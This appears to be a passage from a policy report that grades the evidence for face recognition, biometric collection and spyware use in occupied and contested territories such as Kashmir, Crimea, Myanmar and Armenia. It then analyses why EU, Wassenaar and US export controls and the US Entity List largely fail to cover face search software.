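The announcements list only successes. More than 200,000 pilgrims made the journey in the first eight days of the 2026 season. If half of them passed these cameras, and the software wrongly matched one in a thousand, it would have raised about 100 false alerts. Police have not published how many people they stopped and let go.

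Even the number of facial recognition cameras is easy to get wrong. In June 2026 the news agency IANS reported in *Project Hawk Eye* (2026) that police had installed 416 cameras "and a Facial Recognition System" along the route. The summary above the article described them as 416 cameras with facial recognition. Police may have connected all the cameras to the system, or only a few at the gates where people queue.

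Neither the software's supplier nor its error rates are public, and it is unclear whether similar cameras watch ordinary streets all year. In 2022 the central government sought bids for a 548-site video network in the territory. Biometric Update reported that Indian police were treating a score of 80% as a match, but that threshold means little without a false match rate.

### Crimea and other Russian-held parts of Ukraine

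The best evidence from Crimea concerns data collection. In 2017 Agora, a Russian human rights organisation, described raids in which police sealed off a market or restaurant and took everyone inside to an anti-extremism office. Officers there made them give fingerprints, voice recordings and sometimes saliva for DNA. Hromadske's *How Crimea Became a Testing Ground for Russia’s Surveillance Technology* reports that most of those detained were Muslims, Crimean Tatars or other non-Slavic people, and that Agora had recorded similar round-ups only in Chechnya. Voice samples could help officers identify the speaker on an intercepted call, but it is unknown whether the security services have used them that way.

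Some residents can show how the monitoring affected them. A court jailed the Crimean Tatar activist Remzi Bekirov for three days in March 2017 over social media posts, although he had deleted the posts and the account. The security service took screenshots of the journalist Mykola Semena's computer as he wrote. Both cases meet the highest grade of evidence for online monitoring, but neither involved face recognition.

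The firmest evidence on AI cameras in Crimea is an official announcement. On 17 April 2025 Sergei Aksyonov, the head of Crimea's Russian administration, said that Crimea would begin using a video system that processes footage with AI and passes the results to law enforcement. *Russian Occupation Update, April 21, 2025* (Hird 2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, adds that Russia had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cameras there. The cameras were therefore already installed, but the AI analysis was still planned. A year later Aksyonov created a commission to develop AI in the region.

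The Association of Reintegration of Crimea (2026), a Ukrainian advocacy group, goes much further. It claims that since 2017 Russia has been adding face recognition to cameras in the territory it controls, and suggests this helps explain how quickly protests ended in the areas Russia seized in 2022. The first claim may be right, since Russian police use such systems at home. The second is weak, because soldiers also broke up protests with gunfire and stun grenades. Neither the group nor Hird identifies any resident whom police arrested after a face match.

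The evidence for screening at checkpoints is much better. Ukrainians who went through what Russian forces called "filtration" in 2022, many of them fleeing Mariupol, told Human Rights Watch that officials had photographed their faces, taken their fingerprints and searched their phones. Their accounts agree, and they could see what the officials were doing. The New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank, listed checkpoints, phone searches and networks of face recognition cameras among Russia's methods of control. It is still unclear which databases hold the photographs from 2022, and whether the face recognition cameras now use them.

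Newer claims are harder to judge. *Occupiers launch ID MAX system for total surveillance in temporarily occupied territories*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that the authorities in Henichesk, a town in the Kherson region, have ordered businesses to install a face recognition service, officially to check customers' ages. The only source is the Center for National Resistance, which the Ukrainian military set up to support resistance in occupied areas. The center has contacts that journalists lack, but also an obvious interest in alarming residents about the occupation.

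### Contested areas of Myanmar

Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021, and many people there reject its rule. Ethnic armed groups had already been fighting the army in several border states for decades. On 14 December 2020, seven weeks before the coup, the elected government switched on 335 Huawei cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw. The cameras could recognise faces and number plates, according to Human Rights Watch (2021), and the military took control of them after the coup.

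Evidence from the border states is thinner. One source told Reuters in 2022 that Dahua cameras had been installed in Myitkyina, the capital of Kachin State. Another said security forces had used Huawei cameras since 2019 in Sittwe, in Rakhine State, and nearby villages. Reuters could not read the tenders or visit. A former army captain who defected in 2021 described control rooms in Naypyidaw where soldiers watched the footage. His account supports the claim that the army uses cameras, but not the claim that software picks out faces.

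The authorities screen travellers with a separate system, which witnesses have described closely and which has been shown to affect people. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes a bus stopped at a checkpoint near Mawlamyine, the capital of Mon State, on 2 May 2025. A former medical student on board saw a policeman typing details from passengers' identity cards into a tablet, which connects to a national database that marks wanted people. Later that month, police in Shan State reportedly arrested a student whom the database listed for "financing terrorism", a label she had not known about.

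Campaign groups call PSMS an AI system with face recognition, but sources told Frontier Myanmar that in practice officials were looking up personal details by hand. BNI's *Mon State sees tighter enforcement of PSMS surveillance system* similarly describes officials checking smart cards or national registration numbers.

An arrest figure from Myanmar shows how a claim can become stronger as it is repeated. Frontier Myanmar, citing the local outlet Eleven Media, wrote that police in Mandalay Region arrested 1,657 people at checkpoints between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. The total included people accused of ordinary crimes and alleged deserters. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, describes the same 1,657 people as fugitives whose images matched the database, and does not mention Mandalay. In another submission, it attributes the arrests to "AI-powered targeting technology".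 The police figure may be accurate, but the evidence that software matched faces is much weaker than the evidence that officers typed in numbers.

Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* (2026), published by a research institute in Singapore, cites a local security specialist who believed automated matches of names, numbers and faces had all contributed. It also cites an industry insider who said the authorities had not fully integrated the system and still relied on informants and watch lists compiled by hand. A mix of automated and manual methods seems most likely.

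Myanmar's military can screen travellers only on roads it holds. *State repression increases under the Myanmar military's new leadership*, by ACLED, which maps political violence, found that targeted arrests and abductions were most common in Yangon, Ayeyarwady and Mandalay, which the military controls tightly. Screening probably reaches fewer people in areas where armed groups hold the roads.

### Spyware in Western Sahara and on Armenian phones

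The best-supported case in Western Sahara involves hacking. In March 2022 Amnesty International reported that it had found traces of Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, on two phones belonging to the Sahrawi human rights defender Aminatou Haidar. The most recent infection dated from November 2021. Pegasus gives its operator access to a phone's messages, microphone and camera. NSO says it sells only to governments. Morocco denies using Pegasus, and the traces do not show which customer was responsible.

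No widely cited investigation has documented working face recognition in Laayoune or Dakhla, Western Sahara's main cities. Police there may not have it, or investigators may not have been able to check. Morocco kept the UN human rights office out of the territory for at least nine years after 2015, and has repeatedly turned away foreign journalists and observers.

Armenia and Azerbaijan fought a war in 2020 over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders whose population was then mostly Armenian. Azerbaijan took part of it in that war and the rest in 2023, when almost all the Armenians fled. In May 2023 the digital rights group Access Now, the Citizen Lab, Amnesty International and Armenian researchers reported Pegasus infections on the phones of at least 12 people in Armenia, dating from between October 2020 and December 2022. The victims included journalists, a UN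 official and Anna Naghdalyan, the Armenian foreign ministry's spokeswoman during the war. Her phone was infected at least 27 times.

Technicians detected the infections from traces that the spyware leaves in a phone's logs and backups, so the findings are much firmer than any inference from the presence of a camera. The operator's identity is less certain. The Citizen Lab had found signs of Pegasus customers in Azerbaijan, and the choice of targets fits Azerbaijan's interests, but the investigators could not conclusively link the attacks to a government. Human Rights Watch has separately identified exports of surveillance technology from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan, but those records can't be used to identify who hacked the Armenian phones.

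### Why some places are better documented

The quality of the evidence depends a good deal on access. Amnesty's researchers could walk through East Jerusalem counting cameras, which nobody can safely do in Xinjiang or Henichesk. Local reporters can sometimes fill the gap, but the authorities they report on watch them too. Tech Policy Press describes biometric systems, networked cameras and telecommunications controls in Kashmir that continually monitor people's movements and contacts, which makes it dangerous to be a journalist's source.

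People can leak information only if they have someone to leak it to. In Israel, an organisation collects soldiers' testimony and newspapers publish intelligence officers' criticisms, so the army is unusually well documented for an occupying force. Uyghurs abroad helped to authenticate the files from Xinjiang. According to Human Rights Myanmar, employees and contractors in Myanmar who disclose details of the population database risk prosecution under a 1923 secrecy law and a 2014 counter-terrorism law.

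Local groups do much of the slow work of gathering evidence, usually with little money. Jalal Abukhater of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh told CIVICUS that his side has "very limited resources" against huge companies. Foreign media interest then determines which findings become widely known. Several of the world's largest newspapers have investigated Gaza, whereas the public learned of the arrests in Kashmir largely through police statements that Indian outlets repeated.

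Democracies that sell the equipment also keep records but release few of them. Human Rights Watch asked all 27 EU states for their data on surveillance export licences. The answers supplied only a fraction of the missing information, partly because officials withheld some of it, citing trade secrets, national security and international relations.

So a low grade can mean that a government does little surveillance or that it hides much of what it does. The grades do not rank governments by how much they watch people, or measure harm. Lavender has a lower grade than Kashmir's checkpoints because the officers who described it did not identify the people it marked, although what they alleged was far worse.

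| Case | Highest grade supported | Best evidence | Main unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebron, Wolf systems | Shown to affect people | Soldiers and residents, 2020–2022 | Error rates |
| East Jerusalem, face recognition | Installed | City government's figures, 2020 | Whether it has led to arrests |
| Gaza, face recognition | Shown to affect people | Detention of Mosab Abu Toha, 2023 | Number of false matches |
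| Gaza, Lavender | In daily use | Six officers, 2024 (the army disputes it) | Who was wrongly marked |
| Unit 8200, call archive | In daily use | Microsoft documents and officers, 2025 | Its part in particular arrests or strikes |
| Unit 8200, large language model | Bought (built in-house) | Officers and a public lecture, 2024–2025 | Whether the army uses it |
| Xinjiang, IJOP | Shown to affect people | Aksu list, 2018 | Whether it still runs |
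| Ningxia, platform of the same name | Bought | Contract, January 2020 | Whether police use it |
| Tibet, DNA collection | In daily use | Police reports, 2016–2022 | How police search the samples |
| Tibet, merged police database | Bought | Procurement documents, reported 2024 | Whether it works |
| China, Uyghur and Tibetan language monitoring | Advertised | Minzu University laboratory's website | Whether police have it |
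| China, tools that ChatGPT users described | Advertised | OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Whether anyone ran them |
| Kashmir, face recognition | Shown to affect people | Police announcements, 2025–2026 | False alerts and supplier |
| Crimea, AI video analysis | Advertised | Aksyonov's announcement, April 2025 | Whether it is running |
| Crimea, monitoring of online activity | Shown to affect people | Court cases, reported 2017 | How many people it covers |
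| Russian-held Ukraine, screening | Shown to affect people | Interviews, 2022 | Where the photographs went |
| Henichesk, face scans in shops | Advertised | One Ukrainian military source | Whether shops have installed it |
| Myanmar, checkpoint identity checks | Shown to affect people | Travellers and police, 2025 | Whether software compares faces |
| Myanmar, face recognition cameras | Installed | Naypyidaw, December 2020 | Whether matches lead to arrests |
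| Western Sahara, face recognition | None | None | Whether police have it |
| Western Sahara, Pegasus | Shown to affect people | Phone forensics, 2021 infection | Who operated it |
| Armenia, Pegasus | Shown to affect people | Phone forensics, 2020–2022 infections | Who operated it |

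## Which surveillance tools count as dual-use items

The main export control lists cover equipment for tapping phone traffic and breaking into phones. They do not name face search software or police databases, though both have led officials to stop people in Hebron, Kashmir and Xinjiang. A European company may therefore need a licence to sell a police force a tool for breaking into phones, but not face search software.

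Governments have had several chances to close this gap. They added surveillance tools to export control lists in 2013, and since then the EU and the United States have each considered controls on face recognition.

### The 2013 additions

Today's lists descend from COCOM, a committee Western governments founded in 1950 to restrict exports to the Eastern bloc. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and included Russia from the start. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU* (van Daalen, van Hoboken and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Dutch foreign ministry, describes the use of export controls to prevent human rights abuses abroad as relatively new. Officially, an item on Wassenaar's dual-use list should still be a major or key element in a country's military capabilities.

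Most entries on dual-use control lists read like engineering specifications. One covers computers rated to work below −45°C or above 85°C, unless their makers designed them specially for civilian cars, trains or aircraft. A manufacturer can check that against a data sheet without knowing anything about the customer. Such an entry is much harder to write for software that helps an army control a town.

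Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added surveillance tools to its dual-use list after a series of scandals. In 2013, for example, researchers found evidence that governments in Egypt, Bahrain, Turkmenistan and Myanmar were using FinFisher, a phone-hacking product from Gamma International, according to Human Rights Watch. Gamma denied that the products were from its FinFisher line. That December, Wassenaar's members added entries for intrusion software and internet surveillance systems.

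Wassenaar defines intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and extracts data or changes how the device runs its programs. The entry controls the systems that create, deliver and command this software, which are what a government customer buys, but not the software that ends up on the victim's phone. Spyware like Pegasus fits this description well, although Israel, where its maker is based, is not a Wassenaar member.

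The entry for internet surveillance covers only systems that monitor the backbone of a large network, such as a national one. To be covered, a product must analyse traffic from individual applications, extract content and metadata, and index the results. It must also let the operator search by personal details, such as a name or phone number, and map a person's contacts. The entry excludes systems specially designed for marketing or for managing network quality, as Kim (2021) notes, although they can inspect much of the same traffic.

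When the US government proposed its own version of the intrusion entry in May 2015, Google, Microsoft and many security researchers objected that it was so broad that it would cover their everyday work, because people who test a system's defences also need code that breaks through them. Congress held hearings, and Wassenaar's members later narrowed the wording. The episode made governments more cautious about what they listed. In a 2024 commentary for SIPRI, the Stockholm institute where they work, Bromley and Maletta wrote that the surveillance tools on the EU's list are really "single-use" products, made specifically for police and intelligence agencies. States had so far been unwilling to list surveillance tools with substantial civilian uses.

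### Why face recognition has no entry

Wassenaar's lists have no specific entry for face recognition, as Bromley and Maletta confirmed in November 2025. The existing rules cover it only in limited cases. If a company develops face recognition specially for a listed weapon, such as an armed drone, the controls on weapons software may apply. Members also encourage one another to require licences for unlisted items with a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. A police camera network in Kashmir meets neither condition.

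Wassenaar's guidelines advise members not to list materials or components in general commercial use. Face recognition unlocks phones and cars, checks bank customers and admits people to offices, so a broad entry for it would affect much ordinary trade. The guideline is sensible for most goods, but it makes a surveillance technology harder to list as companies sell it more widely.

Any new entry also needs the agreement of all 42 members, and Russia has reportedly used its veto to block entries for some emerging technologies since its invasion of Ukraine. Surveillance proposals have stalled too, including a Swiss proposal to list services that trick phone companies' servers into revealing a subscriber's location. Others covered data-retention systems, which store intercepted material so that police and intelligence agencies can search it later. Germany and Spain have put such systems on their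 national lists. Those entries come closest to covering an archive like Unit 8200's, although rented cloud storage raises separate questions.

Russia's veto is only part of the explanation, because governments can act without Wassenaar. In September 2025 the EU for the first time added items to its list that the international regimes had not adopted, including quantum computers and some semiconductor technology. All EU states had wanted those items on the list. They have never agreed in the same way about face recognition, and they declined to add it in 2021.

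### The EU's list and its catch-all

The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024) identify six categories of surveillance tool already on the EU's control list.

| Category | Main codes | What the product does |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunication interception | 5A001.f | Picks up calls, data or phone identifiers from radio signals |
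| Internet surveillance | 5A001.j | Monitors a large network and searches its traffic for individuals |
| Intrusion software | 4A005, 4D004 | Creates, delivers or commands programs that hack devices |
| Communication monitoring | 5D001.e | Searches data from phone companies for police, and maps contacts or movements |
| Cryptanalysis | 5A004.a | Defeats encryption |
| Forensic tools | 5A004.b | Extracts data from a device by getting round its lock |

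All six deal with communications, encrypted data or the contents of devices, and none covers cameras, face matching or databases that link petrol purchases to identity cards, like the one police have used in Xinjiang.

Article 5 of the 2021 Dual-Use Regulation covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for use in internal repression, or in serious violations of human rights or of the laws of war. A licensing authority can require a licence to export them. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The reference to the laws of war helps in occupied territory, because an official can ask how the buyer treats residents without first deciding which state the territory belongs to.

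Under the guidelines, an exporter must report a sale only if it has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse. A mere possibility is not enough, but the guidelines also expect the exporter to take steps to find out. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected that an exporter could accept a government's claim of a legitimate purpose and treat any risk as theoretical. Van Daalen and colleagues point out that member states may set a lower threshold in national law. By October 2024 authorities and exporters had made little use of the catch-all, and SIPRI's commentary suggested that exporters did not understand how to apply it. The final guidelines contained none of the case studies that businesses had asked for.

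The catch-all also applies only to products that meet the regulation's definition of a cyber-surveillance item, a test that comes before any question about the buyer. The definition covers dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" (human beings, as opposed to companies) through data from information and telecommunication systems. Most arguments about face recognition concern the words "specially designed" and "covert".

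#### "Specially designed"

The guidelines interpret "specially designed" to mean that the product was developed mainly for covert surveillance, though it may have other uses. This excludes billing, marketing and network security software, even if a police force could misuse it.

The test favours companies with varied customers. Herta, a Spanish face recognition company, markets the same software for crowded places to police, sports venues, shops and public transport operators, so an official would struggle to show that its main purpose was covert surveillance. If a smaller company sold nearly identical software only to intelligence agencies, that software would be easier to classify as dual-use, although both products could do equal harm at a checkpoint.

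#### "Covert"

Under the guidelines, surveillance is covert when people can't objectively expect it. Because they don't know about it, they can't get away from it or adjust their behaviour. The "data doors" at some Xinjiang checkpoints, which secretly read people's phones, are a clear example.

The cameras at Hebron's checkpoints fit the definition poorly because they are in plain view, and residents know that the soldiers' computer recognises them. The guidelines are based on the assumption that people who know about surveillance can avoid it, but a resident whose only way home is through the turnstile can't. The definition suits spyware, which has to be hidden to be useful. An occupying army often has no reason to hide its cameras, and may want residents to see them.

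Officials who want to apply the rule to public places can point to the guidelines, under which surveillance in public can sometimes count as covert if the operator processes the data for purposes the person isn't aware of. In East Jerusalem in 2020, software could analyse pictures from only a small share of the cameras, and a passer-by had no way to know which ones. On this reading, the analysis was covert even though the cameras were in plain view.

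### How "biometrics" came out of the definition

In 2016 the European Commission proposed a definition of cyber-surveillance items that included biometrics, which would have made it possible to control face recognition. Industry and some member states worried about the effect on European companies, and the final definition left the word out.

When negotiators reached a deal in November 2020, Biometric Update's *Informal agreement on restricting exports of biometric surveillance technology reached by EU* reported, citing the Associated Press, that it would limit exports of face recognition. But the definition in the resulting law does not mention face recognition. The term "biometrics data" appears in recital 8, a paragraph of the preamble that helps courts and officials interpret the law but imposes no duties. Under the recital, covert surveillance can include collecting or analysing biometric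 data from information systems.

Van Daalen and colleagues used the law's human rights purpose to argue for a broad reading. They proposed asking whether a product has particular features for covert surveillance, judged by the standards European courts apply to domestic surveillance, such as how sensitive the data is and whether an operator can use the tool indiscriminately. Under that test, face and emotion recognition, location trackers and software that analyses public social media posts could all qualify. The test is easier to meet than one based on a product's main purpose. Their report came out in June 2021, before the Council approved its guidelines.

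The October 2024 guidelines neither clearly include nor clearly exclude face recognition. Surveillance cameras that merely watch the population are not cyber-surveillance items, because they are not specially designed for covert surveillance and need other technology to do more than watch. *EU's New Export Due Diligence Guidelines*, a legal summary from Mondaq, adds that this also applies to high-resolution cameras. But a whole system that combines cameras with AI "could potentially" qualify, as could software that analyses data extracted from information and telecommunication systems, including camera images stored there.

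Bromley and Maletta conclude that the catch-all does not apply to face recognition that draws on openly visible cameras, and a cautious licensing office would probably read the text the same way. The guidelines make this less certain because they refer to complete systems and warn that their examples do not limit the definition. An exporter could sell the cameras, servers and matching software under separate contracts and argue that none of them is the complete system.

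### The American proposal of July 2024

The United States has listed police equipment for human rights reasons since the 1970s, independently of Wassenaar. Its crime control entries include polygraphs, fingerprint analysers and electronic tags for prisoners. On 29 July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports, proposed adding face recognition systems to the entry that covers polygraphs. A companion entry would have covered software specially designed to match faces. BIS argued in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, that face recognition combined with AI lets officials track people on a scale that would once have taken thousands of hours of work.

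The BIS proposal distinguished between identifying a person and confirming that they are who they claim to be. It exempted software that only detects people or objects, and systems that check whether someone may use a device or enter a building. The proposal did not distinguish covert surveillance from other kinds, because BIS saw no remaining effective difference between systems that need the subject's permission and systems that operators can use secretly.

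In its explanation of the draft rule, BIS described a control on systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but the draft entry covered "facial recognition systems", with the exemptions in a note. Exporters would have had to follow the entry, so the control could have reached well beyond crowds. The software entry was also badly worded, because it covered the matching of "voice, fingerprints, or facial features for facial recognition", although facial recognition doesn't use voices or fingerprints.

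The exemption for controlling access would have caused more trouble in occupied territory. The card-and-camera checks on Palestinian workers at some crossings into Israel are authentication, so the scanners would probably have been exempt, even though they control the movement of an occupied population. The draft would also have left room for the maker of a system like Red Wolf to claim the exemption, since its turnstiles also control entry. That claim should fail, because Red Wolf searches a database and enrols people who aren't already in it.

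The National Law Review warned that the proposal would require a licence for exports to most countries and raise hard questions about products such as airport face scanners. BIS expected fewer than 200 licence applications a year from all the changes in the notice, which also included controls on foreign police buyers. That estimate seems low for such a widely used technology, although a single application can cover a large contract.

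The bureau took comments until September 2024. As of November 2025, Bromley and Maletta had found no evidence that the bureau had adopted the rule. In August 2026, more than two years after the proposal, the Federal Register's website still listed it as a proposed rule, and no final version appears to have followed.

### Six products against the definitions

The table applies these rules to six products to show their limits. It assumes that the seller knows the buyer will use the product for repression, so the only question is whether the rules' definitions cover the product. Officials could reasonably disagree about the uncertain answers. The last column covers only the face recognition entries that the United States proposed in 2024, which are not in force.

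| Product | On the EU list? | Within the EU catch-all? | Within the US proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street camera | No | No | No |
| Face-matching software fed by that camera | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| The same software fed by seized phones | No | Arguable | Yes |
| Phone-extraction tool | Yes, if it gets round the lock | Only if unlisted | No, but other US entries cover it |
| Speech-to-text service | No | Unlikely | No |
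| General language model | No | Unlikely | No |

An ordinary street camera is the easiest to exclude, since it would be absurd to license every device that can film a pavement. A camera that recognises faces by itself, as Hikvision claims some of its models can, is harder to classify because it is arguably a complete surveillance system. BIS would probably have treated it as a face recognition system, while EU officials would still have to find that its main purpose was covert surveillance.

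The face-matching software in both rows of the table has the same code, but the EU may classify it differently because the images come from different sources. A person who walks past a visible camera may expect to be watched, but someone in the background of a photograph on a friend's seized phone has no reason to expect police to search for their face. The guidelines also mention software that analyses data extracted from information systems, which closely matches software used to search a seized phone.

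The legal test depends on what the developers designed the software for, but the police decide only later which pictures to load. A general face-matching engine doesn't become "specially designed" for covert surveillance when an officer connects a different folder. The case for classifying the software as dual-use is much stronger if the company sells a separate module for searching the contents of confiscated phones. Whether a tool counts as dual-use may therefore depend on how the exporter designs and markets it.

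The phone-extraction tool is the only one of the six that clearly matches the EU's list. To match the entry, a tool must both extract raw data from a device and bypass the controls that protect it. A cable and a program that copy an unlocked phone would not match, even if a soldier at a checkpoint forced the owner to unlock it. Many of the phone searches that Tibetans and Ukrainians have described could have happened this way, using only unlisted products.

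Speech-to-text software used on intercepted calls is covert, unlike a checkpoint camera, because the callers cannot tell that it is transcribing them. But companies develop transcription mainly for captions, dictation and call centres, so the ordinary product fails the "specially designed" test. A version that a company trained on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and sold to an intelligence agency could well pass it. The US list already controls equipment that identifies people by their voices, which is a different function from transcription.

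A general language model is still further from the definition, because it has many ordinary uses. If Unit 8200 had bought a standard model and added its own archive of calls, the seller would have exported nothing specially designed for surveillance. A model that a contractor had adapted to search intercepted calls would be more likely to meet the definition. These surveillance rules do not determine when model weights need an export licence.

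### Arguments for longer lists

A control list entry applies even if the exporter knows nothing about the buyer's plans. Every sale of a listed product to a destination that requires a licence reaches an official who can look into the buyer. Under the catch-all, the official may never hear of the sale, because a manufacturer that supplies a distributor in the capital can honestly say it had no positive knowledge of a checkpoint in an occupied town. This seems the best argument for listing face search software, since so much of the equipment in disputed territories has arrived through importers and local contractors.

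CDT argues that the EU's focus on tools designed for covert surveillance underestimates the harm of open surveillance, such as scanning faces at a protest, which can discourage people from speaking out. The evidence from East Jerusalem is consistent with this, although it can't separate the effect of software from that of a police watchtower. Freedom House, a US group that promotes democracy, and several other civil society organisations supported the American proposal, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Commerce Department Steps Up to Protect Human Rights*.

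Supporters can also point out that governments already write workable definitions for much more complicated products. An existing entry describes the internet surveillance systems above function by function, so another could describe software that searches a large database for an unknown face. Bromley and Maletta recommend that states clarify whether their rules cover face recognition and consider widening them, especially where AI increases the risk of large-scale misuse.

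### Arguments against longer lists

In July 2020, before it wrote the 2024 proposal, BIS asked the public about new controls on surveillance technology. Of the 22 comments, 11 favoured controls based on end use and end user over longer lists of controlled items. Exporters said the technology was widespread and had too many uses for a list to separate good sales from bad. Carmakers were developing face recognition for keyless entry, and airports used it for security. Some commenters feared that broad controls would slow innovation and weaken American companies without preventing much abuse.

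This objection partly reflects the self-interest of companies that sell the products, and an exemption for cars and phones, like the one BIS later drafted, answers part of it. The objection is stronger for general tools. Israeli officers in Gaza used Google Photos as well as Corsight's specialised software. A control list could plausibly include Corsight's product, but including a free photo service would mean requiring export licences for a large part of the consumer internet.

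Technical thresholds also go out of date. Suppose a government in 2015 had listed only software that missed fewer than 10% of faces in NIST's public-space video test. No product in that test would have met the threshold, but by 2024 leading commercial software would have. Officials can update an entry, but changes to the Wassenaar list require consensus.

A limit on database size would take longer to become outdated, because it depends more on how the software is used than on how good it is. For example, an entry could cover one-to-many searches of more than 10,000 faces. That would exempt most office door systems but include a system holding the faces of the roughly 33,000 Palestinians in Hebron's H2 area. But a company could sell four copies that each held 9,000 faces and let the customer run them together. Software makers can also raise the software's own limit after delivery by sending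 a new licence key. The entry would need to cover such arrangements, and an official would have to know about them.

Despite these difficulties, a narrow list entry for large-scale face search would at least oblige companies to report the most worrying sales. A much broader entry could repeat the mistakes of the 2015 intrusion rule. The EU can reconsider its own definition in the evaluation that the regulation provides for from September 2026. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that it would begin work as early as May.

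## Controls on buyers and on places

The main control lists leave out street cameras and face search software. A government that objects to how the Xinjiang police use these products can instead restrict sales to the police or their suppliers, or restrict deliveries to the region. The United States has mostly restricted buyers in China, while the strictest controls on places apply to the parts of Ukraine that Russia holds.

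### US limits on police equipment

The oldest American human rights controls depend on both the product and the country. A US company needs a licence to export listed crime-control equipment to most countries outside a group of close allies. Licensing officers generally grant it unless there is civil disorder at the destination or a risk that the buyer will use the equipment to abuse human rights.

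After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, Congress suspended licences for exporting crime-control equipment to China, although a president can waive the ban. The suspension is simple to apply because it covers every Chinese buyer, but it applies only to items on the crime-control list. That list omits the cameras, processors and disk drives that a video network needs. Thirty years after Tiananmen, an American company could still lawfully sell ordinary processors to the firms that equipped the Xinjiang police.

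### How a buyer gets onto the Entity List

The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who goes on it. Adding a name takes a majority vote, which means three votes when four departments take part. Removal must be unanimous, so any one department can block it.

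The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to show that the organisation broke a law, and the Commerce Department does not have to ask for public comment first.

For a listed buyer, the licence requirement can cover everything subject to US export rules, including an office laptop that unlisted buyers in the same city could order without a licence. It applies whether the listed organisation is the purchaser, a middleman or the end user, so an American supplier can't avoid it by selling to an unlisted trader who is buying for a listed company.

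### The Xinjiang listings of October 2019

On 9 October 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) put 28 Chinese organisations on the list over Xinjiang. Twenty of them belonged to the police: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and the police college. One of the local bureaus was in Aksu, where the leaked list of detainees came from.

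The other eight were companies. Hikvision and Dahua were two of the world's largest makers of networked cameras, according to the Security Industry Association's *Impact Expected From Commerce Department's Rules* (2019). SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu develop face recognition, and iFlytek develops speech recognition. Meiya Pico makes tools for extracting data from phones and computers, and Yixin works on network security.

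The committee found that the police bureaus were acting against US foreign policy interests and that the companies were enabling this conduct. It cited their part in mass arbitrary detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. But it gave the same reason for all 28 and published no evidence about any single company, so a reader of the notice can't tell what iFlytek, for example, had supplied to the police.

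The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the United States had used the list against companies over alleged human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods covered by US export rules. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, said the aim was to keep American technology from being used to repress minorities. But the listing cuts Hikvision off from American parts whether they would end up in a camera in Kashgar or in a supermarket car park in Manchester. This makes the control easier to enforce, because suppliers only have to recognise the buyer's name, not trace each part. It also makes the control more a sanction on the company than a restriction on surveillance in Xinjiang.

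Licensing officers apply a presumption of denial to almost everything, but they consider a small group of products case by case, mainly equipment that detects explosives or protects people against chemical and biological agents. A police bureau in Xinjiang might still obtain an American explosives detector, for example. The notice also withdrew the exceptions that let exporters ship some goods without a licence, though shipments already on their way could continue.

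A list of names is limited by what officials know about who does what. The eight companies in the 2019 notice did not include the CETC subsidiary that had supplied the IJOP, the police platform that flagged residents for investigation, and the United States did not list that subsidiary until July 2021. The notice named no police bureau in Tibet, although police there had been collecting DNA from ordinary residents since 2016.

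### What a listing leaves open

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy but not what it can sell. Hikvision can still sell cameras to an importer in Israel or a contractor in Myanmar. Other U.S. laws bar the company's products from federal buildings and, increasingly, from the American market, but they do not apply to buyers abroad.

US export rules also cover only some of the world's goods. They apply to products made in or shipped from the United States, and to foreign products that contain enough controlled American content, usually more than 25% of their value. If a factory in Malaysia makes a 100-dollar camera module with 20 dollars' worth of controlled American parts, it can usually sell the module to Hikvision without US permission. The United States can extend its rules to goods made abroad with American technology, as it did against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, but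 the 2019 notice did not do this for the surveillance companies. The rules do not cover a Chinese camera made only from Chinese parts, even if the buyer is a listed police bureau.

Listings are also limited because they apply only to the organisation they name, not to subsidiaries that are separate legal entities. American exporters were supposed to treat a listed parent company as a warning sign, but they did not automatically need a licence to sell to its subsidiary. A listed company could therefore buy through a subsidiary until officials noticed and listed the subsidiary too.

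On 30 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with what became known as the affiliates rule. It extended the controls to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations, alone or together. If a listed camera maker held 30% of a parts buyer and a listed AI company held 25%, the rule would cover the buyer because their combined stake was 55%, even though neither controlled it. Exporters would have had to find out who owned their customers, which is laborious and sometimes impossible where company registers are incomplete.

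The rule was in effect for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, then extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), which gave no policy reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the trade truce between the United States and China.

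China's half of the exchange supports that reading. On 9 November 2026, the day the American extension took effect, China's commerce ministry announced that it would extend by two months the suspension of export controls that China had imposed on 16 American organisations in April 2025. The ministry attributed the decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

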